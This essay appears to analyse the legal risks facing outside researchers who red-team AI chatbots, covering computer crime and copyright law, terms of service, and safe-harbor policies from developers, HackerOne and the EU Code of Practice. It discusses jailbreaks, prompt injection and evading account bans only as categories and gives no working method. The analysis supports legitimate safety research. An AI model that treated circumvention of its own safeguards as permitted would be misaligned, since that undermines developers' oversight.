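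Companies can also sue under the CFAA, usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of responding to an intrusion counts, so 25 hours of staff time at $200 an hour would reach that amount. But in *Van Buren*, the Court linked "loss" to technological harm such as corrupted files. A company whose only cost was studying an embarrassing publication would probably struggle to meet that test.

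### What the Justice Department counts as good faith

The CFAA has no exception for research, but on May 19, 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under it. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must also be designed to avoid harm, and the tester must use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that class of device or service, or of the people who use it. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it for extortion doesn't qualify, even if they call it research.

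Measuring self-harm advice probably isn't "security" research in this sense. The results would promote the safety of people who use chatbots, as the end of the definition requires. But the definition starts with the purpose of the access, and dangerous advice to an ordinary user is a behavioral flaw that involves no attacker. The same is true of bias and manipulation. Research on prompt injection easily fits the definition, and there is a good argument that research on jailbreaks for weapons information does too, because both involve an attacker.

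Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, has the same doubt. She said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's wording had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI systems, and Cohen was still describing the gap in January 2026. Prosecutors seem sympathetic. In April 2024 the head of the department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI, but that letter doesn't bind prosecutors.

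The gap matters less to the self-harm researcher than it first appears, because another part of the 2022 policy covers her. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department will also decline to prosecute people solely for exceeding what a contract allows. The department's examples of conduct that shouldn't lead to charges include creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which the academics in *Sandvig* wanted to do. If the researcher did nothing worse than break the chatbot company's terms, she doesn't need to prove that her work was about security. The definition matters for testers who go further, for example by entering a part of the company's system that customers can't normally reach.

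The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* notes that the policy made official a position the department had long held informally. The policy therefore probably changed few charging decisions. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that researchers can't rely on it to protect them from liability, because it doesn't affect civil suits under the CFAA. States also have their own computer crime laws and prosecutors, and a future attorney general could withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

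Good faith also depends on what the researcher does with her results. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of her 5,000 tests, about 10 transcripts contain it. Publishing those 10 in full, with working advice on self-harm, would make it harder to argue that she had designed the work to avoid harm. She could instead remove the dangerous passages from the 10 and publish the other 4,990 in full. Readers could still check most of her counting.

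### Copyright law and the ban on bypassing access controls

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) is mainly about piracy, but its section 1201 has worried security researchers for decades. It forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. A researcher who breaks the encryption on a voting machine to examine its code could violate section 1201 without copying anything for sale.

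Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption protects good-faith security research, which it defines in nearly the same words as the Justice Department does. It applies to devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, such as a voting machine bought at auction, or to computers whose owner or operator has agreed to the testing. A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so an outsider would need the developer's permission to qualify, and would then have little need for the exemption.

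A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the self-harm researcher's 5,000 prompts counted as one, she would owe between $1 million and $12.5 million. In 2024, the Copyright Office answered the question of whether a prompt can count.

Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Office for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and other supporters wanted it to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, infringement and harmful output, because they worried that the existing exemption didn't cover flaws unrelated to security. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, argued in a joint letter with academic researchers that unclear protection was likely to discourage good-faith work. It cited the many people who had signed a public letter on the subject.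 Trade groups for app makers, film studios and other copyright owners opposed the request, mostly because they thought it was too broad. The owners of the copy protection on DVDs worried that it would cover disc players with AI features.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register called research into harmful AI model behaviors socially important but recommended against an exemption for it, because she thought the research described to her probably didn't violate section 1201. The Library of Congress (2024) followed her recommendation in rules that took effect on October 28, 2024.

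The Register began with two of the statute's definitions and applied them to the three obstacles that the supporters had named. A measure controls access only if, in its ordinary operation, a person must apply some information, process or treatment to get in, such as a password. Circumvention means descrambling, bypassing, disabling or otherwise impairing that measure.

- **Accounts.** A login screen is a classic access control. But the researchers used valid passwords, and most district courts have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even when the user has no permission. Opening a new account after a ban isn't circumvention either.
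- **Rate limits.** A cap on how many prompts a user can send doesn't require any information to get in. It only requires the user to slow down. A script that waits and tries again is closer to obeying the cap than to breaking it, and OpenAI's own instructions explain how to write one.
- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and training don't lock users out of the system, since an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. A jailbreak may defeat the developer's intentions, but the system processes it in the same way as any other prompt.

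The first conclusion is the strongest, because several courts had already reached it. The one about safeguards depends more on the Register's own reading. She observed that safeguards are statistical and let some harmful material through, citing a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content without any attack. That is weak support, since a measure that often fails can still control access, and developers have improved their filters since then. Her better argument is that a filter controls which answers a user receives, not access to the developer's program, which the user is already permitted to use. She acknowledged that one kind of jailbreak, which adds seemingly random text to a prompt, comes closest to traditional circumvention.

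The Register also looked for evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. Supporters described account suspensions by Baidu and bans by Midjourney, an image generation company. She accepted that these had obstructed research, but neither example showed that section 1201 was the cause. Such evidence is hard to find, because a researcher who drops a project for fear of a lawsuit seldom leaves a record of it. The Register said that supporters didn't necessarily need to show an actual threat, but she wanted some objective reason for the fear because she doubted that a section 1201 claim would succeed.

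She added that an exemption might do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. That is a reasonable concern. If the Office had exempted only academics, for example, a company could have told independent testers that they were breaking the law by sending the same prompts.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the outcome as a denial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasons for it, because the Office had stated that common techniques such as jailbreak prompts and new accounts don't violate section 1201 on their own. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the government agency that advises the Office on exemptions, supported an exemption for trustworthiness research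 but agreed with the Register about almost all the techniques. NTIA (2024) had also asked the Office to say so explicitly whenever it refused a request because section 1201 already didn't cover the conduct, since a bare refusal gives researchers no useful information.

The Office's explanation is persuasive, but a court could disagree, and the Register wrote that she was not approving of new accounts opened to get around a ban. Her conclusions apply to the techniques described to her, so they don't protect someone who steals a password or breaks into a server. The self-harm researcher logged in with her own password and typed ordinary questions, so her risk under section 1201 is very small. The Register also thought that any copying of protected work in this kind of research would probably be fair use, which helps with publishing the results.

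The U.S. Copyright Office is considering a new round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions closed on August 24, 2026, and the Office has grouped the new requests into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should last until October 2030. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was hindering their work. Unless one of the ten classes covers that work, they will have to rely on her 2024 reasoning until at least 2030.

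### Terms of service

The Register concluded that the real restrictions on this research were contracts and the companies' enforcement of them. Anyone who opens an account agrees to the company's terms of service, and breaking them can be a breach of contract even when it isn't a crime.

In 2025 the largest developers all had rules against getting around safeguards. OpenAI's terms prohibited bypassing its protective measures. Anthropic prohibited jailbreaking without prior authorization, and Google prohibited it outside the company's own testing programs. SpaceXAI exempted its official red team and people it had approved. Meta's policy for its newer Llama models prohibited circumventing safety measures, although Meta could do little to enforce this against someone running a downloaded copy. Companies revise these terms often, so a tester should save a copy of the version in force on the day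 of the test.

The self-harm researcher may not have broken any of these rules if she asked plain questions, since a plain question doesn't bypass anything. Her script is a bigger problem because OpenAI's 2025 terms prohibited extracting output automatically, and Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited using scripts except through its interface for programmers. She could avoid the problem by paying for that kind of interface, which companies design for automated use. But the model may behave differently there, so the legally safest method may not show how it behaves in the consumer app, which is what a worried parent wants to know.

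The terms generally left customers free to publish what a chatbot told them. Vulnerability reporting programs can be more restrictive, and Anthropic's includes secrecy terms. But in its disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company also supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Someone who never uses a program has a good argument that its secrecy rules don't apply to her, but she also gives up any protection it offers.

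The same policy tells good-faith researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for ordinary security holes, where one successful login to someone else's account is proof enough and a second only exposes more private data. But the rule works badly for the self-harm researcher, who needs thousands of tests to measure a failure rate. A company applying it literally could say that she stopped acting in good faith when she kept testing after the first bad answer.

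Breach of contract can lead to a ban, a lawsuit or both. A ban is much more likely, because it costs the company almost nothing and needs no judge. It can also happen by accident, since an automated system can't easily distinguish thousands of test messages about self-harm from real distress or abuse. In a lawsuit, the company would generally have to show what the breach cost it. The researcher paid for her prompts, so the direct loss is close to zero. The company might seek damages for customers it lost after she published, but in 2024 a federal judge in California rejected a similar contract claim that X brought over a nonprofit's critical research.

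No US prosecutor or AI company appears to have publicly brought a case against an outside researcher for prompting a chatbot to measure harmful behavior. The closest example in the Copyright Office's record is a 2024 court filing in which OpenAI, defending itself against the New York Times's copyright suit, accused the newspaper of hacking ChatGPT to produce evidence. OpenAI was not suing over the prompts. The lack of cases suggests that a lawsuit over ordinary testing is unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the law does no harm, because companies that can ban a tester have little need to sue, and the law may keep cautious researchers from testing at all.

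### Material that is illegal to create or hold

Child sexual abuse material is different because good intentions may not protect a researcher. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute such images, including computer-generated images that look like real children. Prosecutors must show that the person knew what the material was, but they don't have to show a bad motive, and there is no general exception for research. Longpre and colleagues call cases involving this material "strict-liability cases", which is slightly too strong for the federal offenses because they require that knowledge.

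This creates a problem for anyone testing an image generator, because a successful test can itself be the crime. Federal law has a narrow defense for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That would suit someone who came across an image by accident, but not someone testing systematically. If an image generator failed in 0.2% of 5,000 tests, the tester would have about 10 illegal images. The defense also doesn't cover producing them.

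The Hacking Policy Council told the Copyright Office that the security exemption might not cover some research, such as getting a model to produce synthetic abuse material. Even if the Office had granted the Council's request, the exemption would have lifted only the ban on circumvention, so outsiders should not try to produce this material.

That leaves models largely untested by outsiders for one of the worst things they can do. To address this, the UK government proposed in November 2025 to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test whether models can generate such material, under conditions meant to protect the testers and prevent leaks. This seems better than a general good-faith defense, which people who collect the material could also try to use.

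The federal laws on child sexual abuse material cover images, so they don't affect a researcher who collects text about self-harm. She should still plan what to do if a test unexpectedly produces something illegal, particularly if the chatbot can generate pictures.

### Statutory defenses

A policy or a promise can change quickly, so researchers would be safer with a defense written into law, but US states haven't supplied one. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on the most advanced AI models. The bills regulate developers, and none contains a safe harbor for security research done with AI. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". This places no duty on researchers, but a developer might respond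 by blocking people who use its model for honest security work.

In December 2025, Portugal amended its cybercrime law to give a defense to people who access a system without permission to find vulnerabilities and improve security. To qualify, testers can't seek any financial gain beyond their normal pay, and they must immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center. They can do only what is needed to find the flaw, and they can't use methods such as phishing or malware. They must also keep the data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair.

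These conditions work well for a researcher who finds a security flaw in a hospital's website, but they would be awkward for the self-harm researcher. Her main contribution is a published measurement, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to keep data confidential and then delete it. Nobody can say exactly when a harmful tendency has been repaired, so the ten days might never begin. It is also unclear whether the tendency counts as a vulnerability. She needs the defense, however, only if using her own account counts as unauthorized access, which is hard to argue about a service that is open to the public.

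The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defense for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. If the defense protects only people who look for vulnerabilities, it will leave out the same AI research as the US policy does. The government could avoid this by also covering tests for other serious risks to users' safety.

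The British researcher would also have to be careful about publishing. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to intentionally encourage or assist someone's serious self-harm. A researcher who reports how often the chatbot failed and removes the dangerous advice clearly shows that they don't intend this. Someone who posts the ten worst replies in full, with no warning or explanation, would have a harder time explaining their intent.

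## Safe harbor: promises not to sue or ban researchers

The chatbot company could remove most of the self-harm researcher's remaining risk by promising not to retaliate against good-faith research. Security researchers call such a promise a safe harbor. A legal safe harbor is a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to legal action, and a technical safe harbor is a promise that it will not lead to an account ban or other loss of access. The researcher needs both, because with only the legal promise the company could still ban her halfway through her 5,000 prompts, and with only the technical one it could still sue her when she publishes. Someone who tests a downloaded copy of an open-weight model needs only the legal promise, because there is no account to ban.

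Legal safe harbors are common in software. Disclose.io offers a standard clause, *Safe Harbor*, that any company can add to its disclosure policy. The company agrees to treat research under the policy as authorized, to waive any terms of service that would interfere with it, and not to sue over bypassing technical controls or accidental violations made in good faith. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others.

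A safe harbor is open to anyone who meets its conditions, including people the company would never have selected. It differs from permission, which a company gives to a particular person for a particular job. OpenAI gives this kind of permission to a network of outside red teamers. It selects them from applicants, commissions the work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

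A safe harbor is much weaker than immunity, which would protect a tester from legal action by anyone. A company can give up its own claims, but it can't stop a prosecutor, another company or an injured user from taking the tester to court.

Privileged access gives an evaluator something ordinary customers don't get, such as internal documents or a version of the model without safeguards. It usually comes with a contract that determines how much freedom the evaluator keeps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, received nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risk and didn't need their approval to publish it. Under another arrangement, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers take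 part in such evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of power over the terms. The self-harm researcher sees much less of the model from her ordinary account, but she has no contract that lets the company edit her findings.

### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared how seven developers treated outside testers. These are some of the results:

| Developer | Legal safe harbor | Gave users reasons for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
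|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Partial | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and each company kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI's had a similar scope until the company read a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper and added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This shows that outside criticism can lead a developer to change its policy. But the word "academic" seems to leave out journalists and independent testers, and Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

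None of the seven had a technical safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge how many of the suspensions were mistakes.

They proposed that every developer make two commitments. Under the legal one, the company would:

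- bring no claim under the DMCA for getting around its protective measures
- treat the research as authorized under the CFAA
- waive any terms of use that prohibit the research
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues

Under the technical commitment, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would offer an access program with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly penalized.

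In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report vulnerabilities promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both commitments would cover everything the company's usage policy forbids the model to produce, so the self-harm research would qualify whether or not it counts as security research.

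Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. That seems right, because a company is most likely to doubt a researcher's motives when the findings embarrass it.

### Would criminals claim protection?

Longpre and colleagues wrote that protection would depend on what someone did, not on who they claim to be, and that a court could examine this afterward. People who want to misuse a model therefore couldn't get protection just by saying they are researchers. For example, a fraudster who used a jailbreak to write phishing emails wouldn't have reported it to the developer or tried to avoid harm, so the company could still sue him. Longpre and colleagues took the idea from a 2022 proposal to protect research on social media platforms.

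This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a company decides whether to sue after the event, when it has evidence. It is less convincing for bans, because a developer's filter has to act while someone is still asking for dangerous instructions, when an honest tester's prompts can look the same as a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that this is the difficult part of a technical safe harbor and suggested two ways to handle it.

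One option is for universities, nonprofits or a government program to vet researchers in advance. Each organization would issue traceable access keys to the researchers it approved and be responsible for any misuse of those keys. This would keep out most criminals. But an independent tester may have no institution to vouch for her, and a university responsible for misuse may refuse to approve the most important tests.

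The other is to ban first and hear appeals later, under published criteria and ideally with independent reviewers. Anyone can appeal, so the reviewers would have to distinguish researchers from everyone else. Suppose a filter bans 10,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to researchers, and every banned user appeals. If the reviewers believe 95% of the researchers and are fooled by only 2% of everyone else, they restore 95 researchers' accounts and 198 others. About two-thirds of the restored accounts then belong to people who should have stayed banned. A company can tolerate that if those people were asking about self-harm or writing hateful jokes, but not if they were asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

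Researchers could make the reviewers' job easier by registering a test plan before they start, a process Longpre and colleagues sketched. A plan dated before the ban is much better evidence than an explanation written after it. For the most dangerous subjects, developers will probably insist on vetting in advance.

### What has changed since the review

The review dates from March 2024 and covered systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. That month, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. Nearly a year later, some of the same researchers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. They contrasted this with many AI companies' promise at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The 2025 brief relied on the 2024 review, so it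 isn't independent evidence that nothing had changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their reporting programs. Google and Meta still excluded jailbreaks from theirs in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere have signed a European code that includes a promise not to retaliate, while Meta, Inflection and Midjourney have not. Companies that want to protect AI research but don't want to draft their own text can now use a standard one.

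### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to the short text in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

The company declares good-faith AI research to be authorized activity, which settles the main question under the CFAA, at least for claims the company itself might bring. The declaration covers research on AI systems the company owns or controls, provided the tester reports the research to the company while the program is active. A tester who publishes without reporting gets no protection. Read literally, the clause also excludes someone who ran 5,000 prompts, found nothing wrong and reported nothing, so that tester would need to report the clean result to be covered.

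The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it. It promises not to sue the tester or report her to the authorities, even if she bypassed technical protections. If someone else sues her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and the company has the information.

The definition of good faith follows the Justice Department's closely but is broader. It covers work on a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so research on bias or dangerous advice fits even when there is no attacker. It also drops the word "solely", so a journalist who tests a chatbot partly to get a story could qualify, as long as the work avoids harm and the results are used mainly to promote safety.

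HackerOne's safe harbor requires that the results promote the safety or security of the AI system or of "those who use" it. This wording may leave out people harmed by a system they don't use, such as women marked down by an employer's hiring model. A researcher could argue that making the model fairer also makes it safer, but a company that disliked the findings could disagree. HackerOne could fix this by adding "or are affected by" after "those who use".

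The text gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and reverse engineering or copying the system to build a competing product. These exclusions are reasonable, and the self-harm researcher could easily comply with them.

Finally, the company can't authorize research on anyone else's systems, and the text includes a warning that third parties are not bound. By contract, a company can waive only its own right to sue.

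The text contains no promise about account bans. The exemption from the terms of service may help, since a company would be embarrassed to ban a researcher for breaking a rule it had lifted for her. But the exemption wouldn't prevent an automated ban or give her a right to appeal one.

In its guidance for companies, HackerOne adds that neither side should decide alone what counts as good faith, and that a company can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the sides disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field. The statement doesn't include these rules, so a researcher in a dispute would be in a stronger position if the company had written them into its own policy.

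HackerOne includes its older safe harbor for software in new programs by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change what a company's program covers, so a developer could display the badge for AI research and still list jailbreaks as out of scope. A tester would then have to ask whether her jailbreak research was protected.

No leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's launch announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any adopters. In the record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 2026, the fields for the AI and software safe harbors are both empty, so the empty AI field is weak evidence of a decision either way. But the policy uses Anthropic's own safe harbor wording, which is considerably narrower than HackerOne's.

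### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to find and report vulnerabilities under its rules. The policy covers Anthropic's websites and applications but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of the models' answers. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues at a separate email address, but the policy doesn't extend the safe harbor to them.

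Under the policy, Anthropic alone determines whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to this sole discretion in 2024, and HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty program, advises against it. Anthropic kept the wording in its bounty terms of May 2026, which also exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

Both documents also require researchers to keep a vulnerability secret until Anthropic gives written notice or confirmation, and neither sets a deadline for Anthropic to give it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but the researcher still doesn't know when she can publish.

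Because the policy excludes model behavior, the self-harm researcher's finding doesn't count as a vulnerability. The safe harbor therefore doesn't protect her, but the secrecy rule doesn't seem to apply to her either. She can email her results to Anthropic and publish them the next day without breaking the disclosure policy. If Anthropic objects, she has to rely on ordinary law and the company's goodwill.

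The bounty terms require testers to use a HackerOne email address for their accounts and add their HackerOne name to each request. A developer could help protect researchers from bans by using the same kind of label to send a suspicious account to a human reviewer before closing it. But a company could treat labeled requests more carefully than others, so a researcher who wants to know what ordinary users see would have to run some tests without the label and compare the results.

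### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI spreads its rules across several pages. On its main disclosure page, OpenAI invites vulnerability research by "hackers acting in good faith" and leaves the detailed rules to its bounty program. Its policy on cataloging vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behavior, which OpenAI asks people to report through dedicated channels.

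The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 is one of those channels. It accepts reports of hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to evade account controls such as bans. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI takes applications for private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. Acceptance into a campaign gives a tester permission for that work, but it doesn't protect testers who were turned down or never applied.

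OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty contains no promise about lawsuits, bans or publication dates. OpenAI's 2024 safe harbor for academic safety research was broader than anything in Anthropic's disclosure policy, but a tester would need to check whether the bounty rules still include it when she starts.

OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' products. Its policy for those cases sets no strict timeline for publication and lets OpenAI tell coordinators or the public without the vendor's consent. Anyone who finds a flaw needs that freedom when the vendor stalls, including outsiders who find flaws in AI models.

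### Measure 3.5 of the EU Code

The strongest written promise comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show this another way. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The people who led the drafting expected this chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies.

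Measure 3.5 of the chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers outside testing as part of monitoring after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

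A signatory also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators because of their testing or publication. This covers both lawsuits and bans. The promise holds as long as evaluators meet five conditions:

- They don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the company allows it.
- They don't deliberately access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
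- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone. Publishing on an agreed schedule doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

Because the company writes the procedure, the last condition would normally let it silence an evaluator. Measure 3.5 prevents this by requiring the procedure to state that the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. That is six weeks, compared with Transluce's 60 days and the usual 90. The company can take longer only if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

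The time limit suits behavioral flaws fairly well. A finding that a model manipulates its users gives attackers little help, so the exception shouldn't apply and the evaluator can publish after six weeks at most. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well qualify for a longer delay. But the text doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over the exception, and a company could be tempted to delay embarrassing results by calling them dangerous.

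The promise leaves out most of the people this research depends on. It protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those given access under the published criteria. The self-harm researcher, testing through her own account, probably isn't one of them. In 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still consulting experts on what qualifications and independence evaluators need, so exactly who the promise covers may stay unclear for some time. The promise also doesn't cover companies that build apps on these models, or harms unrelated to the capabilities of the most advanced models, such as bias in a simple hiring tool.

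By September 2026, 21 organizations had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, still listed under its old name xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Many of the other signatories are small companies whose models probably aren't advanced enough for that chapter to apply.

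No signatory appears to have published a disclosure procedure with the 30-business-day limit. Anthropic's disclosure policy dates from February 2025, before the Code, and its newer bounty terms have no deadline. Anthropic may have separate terms for the evaluators it selects, but Measure 3.5 requires the procedure to be public. Until a signatory publishes its procedure, its evaluators can't be sure which rules they must follow to keep their protection.

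The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. An evaluator who suffers retaliation could complain to the AI Office, but the Code itself doesn't give her grounds to sue. The Commission could easily start with the missing procedures, since it can check a public document without investigating anyone.

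### US state bills

None of the ten U.S. state bills reviewed in Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses advanced models. Four of the bills are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review covered people who use a model to test other systems, such as a client's network. It didn't examine research into the behavior of the models themselves, so it doesn't show how the bills would treat the self-harm researcher.

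The review helps explain why honest users get banned. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, often defined as those causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary security research falls far below these thresholds. But developers have to act before such harm occurs, so they block abilities that might lead to it, and their filters also catch honest testers. Disclose.io presents this explanation as an inference, and developers were already refusing testers' requests before any of the bills existed.

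Connecticut's law handles the problem best because it defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner granted, so a test the owner has approved is not an attack. But the definition only affects which risks a developer must plan for. The developer can still treat an approved test as misuse and close the tester's account, which a safe harbor would forbid.

### A tester banned by an automated filter

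OpenAI closed a security researcher's account on October 23, 2026, for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher, known online as @log4j, had been using OpenAI's service to help analyze the software in his own Samsung television, and he lost access to a balance of about $500. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that the ban drew wide criticism online. An OpenAI researcher responded that such blocks were mostly accidents because the line between research and abuse is hard to draw. After 11 days, OpenAI restored the account and apologized.

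He was using the model as a tool, not testing it, but the self-harm researcher could lose her account in the same way. An eleven-day ban might also ruin her measurement, because if the company updated the chatbot during that time, her prompts from before and after the ban would test different versions. If she were less well known, she might wait much longer for a person to look at her case.

Anthropic's policy promises only not to take legal action, so it wouldn't help a researcher whose account was banned. Under HackerOne's text, she could argue that the company had lifted the rule she was banned for breaking, but she would have no right to an appeal. The 2024 proposal would give her the right to an appeal and, if she had acted in good faith, to get her account back.

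Measure 3.5 might protect a researcher if the company had selected her as an evaluator. A company could argue that an automatic ban isn't retaliation, since nobody meant to punish her. That argument would be much weaker if she explained her work and the company still refused to restore her account. The Commission could settle this by stating that a signatory must promptly reverse any ban that results from an approved test.

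### A tester who publishes on day 10

Suppose the self-harm researcher reports her results and, because parents need to know, publishes them ten days later without the dangerous passages. This is defensible for a behavioral flaw, since waiting longer would leave users unprotected without keeping anything useful from attackers.

A researcher who publishes a flaw before the agreed confidentiality period ends might still lose the protection of the 2024 proposal, even if attackers can't use the flaw. The proposal covers all harmful model behavior but adopts the software rule that researchers keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues applied that condition to "vulnerabilities", and a developer could easily interpret the word to include her finding. The proposal would work better with a shorter period, or none, for flaws that attackers can't use.

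HackerOne's text sets no waiting period. Because the researcher reported first and removed the dangerous advice, she would probably remain protected, unless the company's program had its own rule about timing. If she had published a working jailbreak for weapons information on day 10, she would struggle to show that she had designed the work to avoid harm.

Under Measure 3.5, whether an evaluator may publish on day 10 depends on the company's published procedure. The company can make evaluators wait up to 30 business days, but it can also set a shorter wait that allows publication on day 10. If the procedure requires the full 30 business days, an evaluator who publishes on day 10 has broken the fifth condition and can no longer rely on the promise.

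### A tester whose app runs on another company's model

Suppose she tests the tutoring app that encouraged a pupil to harm himself. The app's maker has adopted HackerOne's text, but the model belongs to a different developer.

The app's maker has promised not to sue the researcher, but the model's developer has made no such promise. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, excludes systems that third parties own or control. Measure 3.5 binds developers of advanced models, not companies that build on them, and she isn't one of the developer's selected evaluators anyway.

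The developer is still unlikely to sue her, since she has no account with it and has agreed to none of its terms. The greater danger is to the app, because her prompts reach the model through the app maker's account. Thousands of messages about self-harm could lead the developer's filter to suspend that account and cut off every pupil who uses the app. The app's maker might then ban her to protect itself, which its legal safe harbor would allow.

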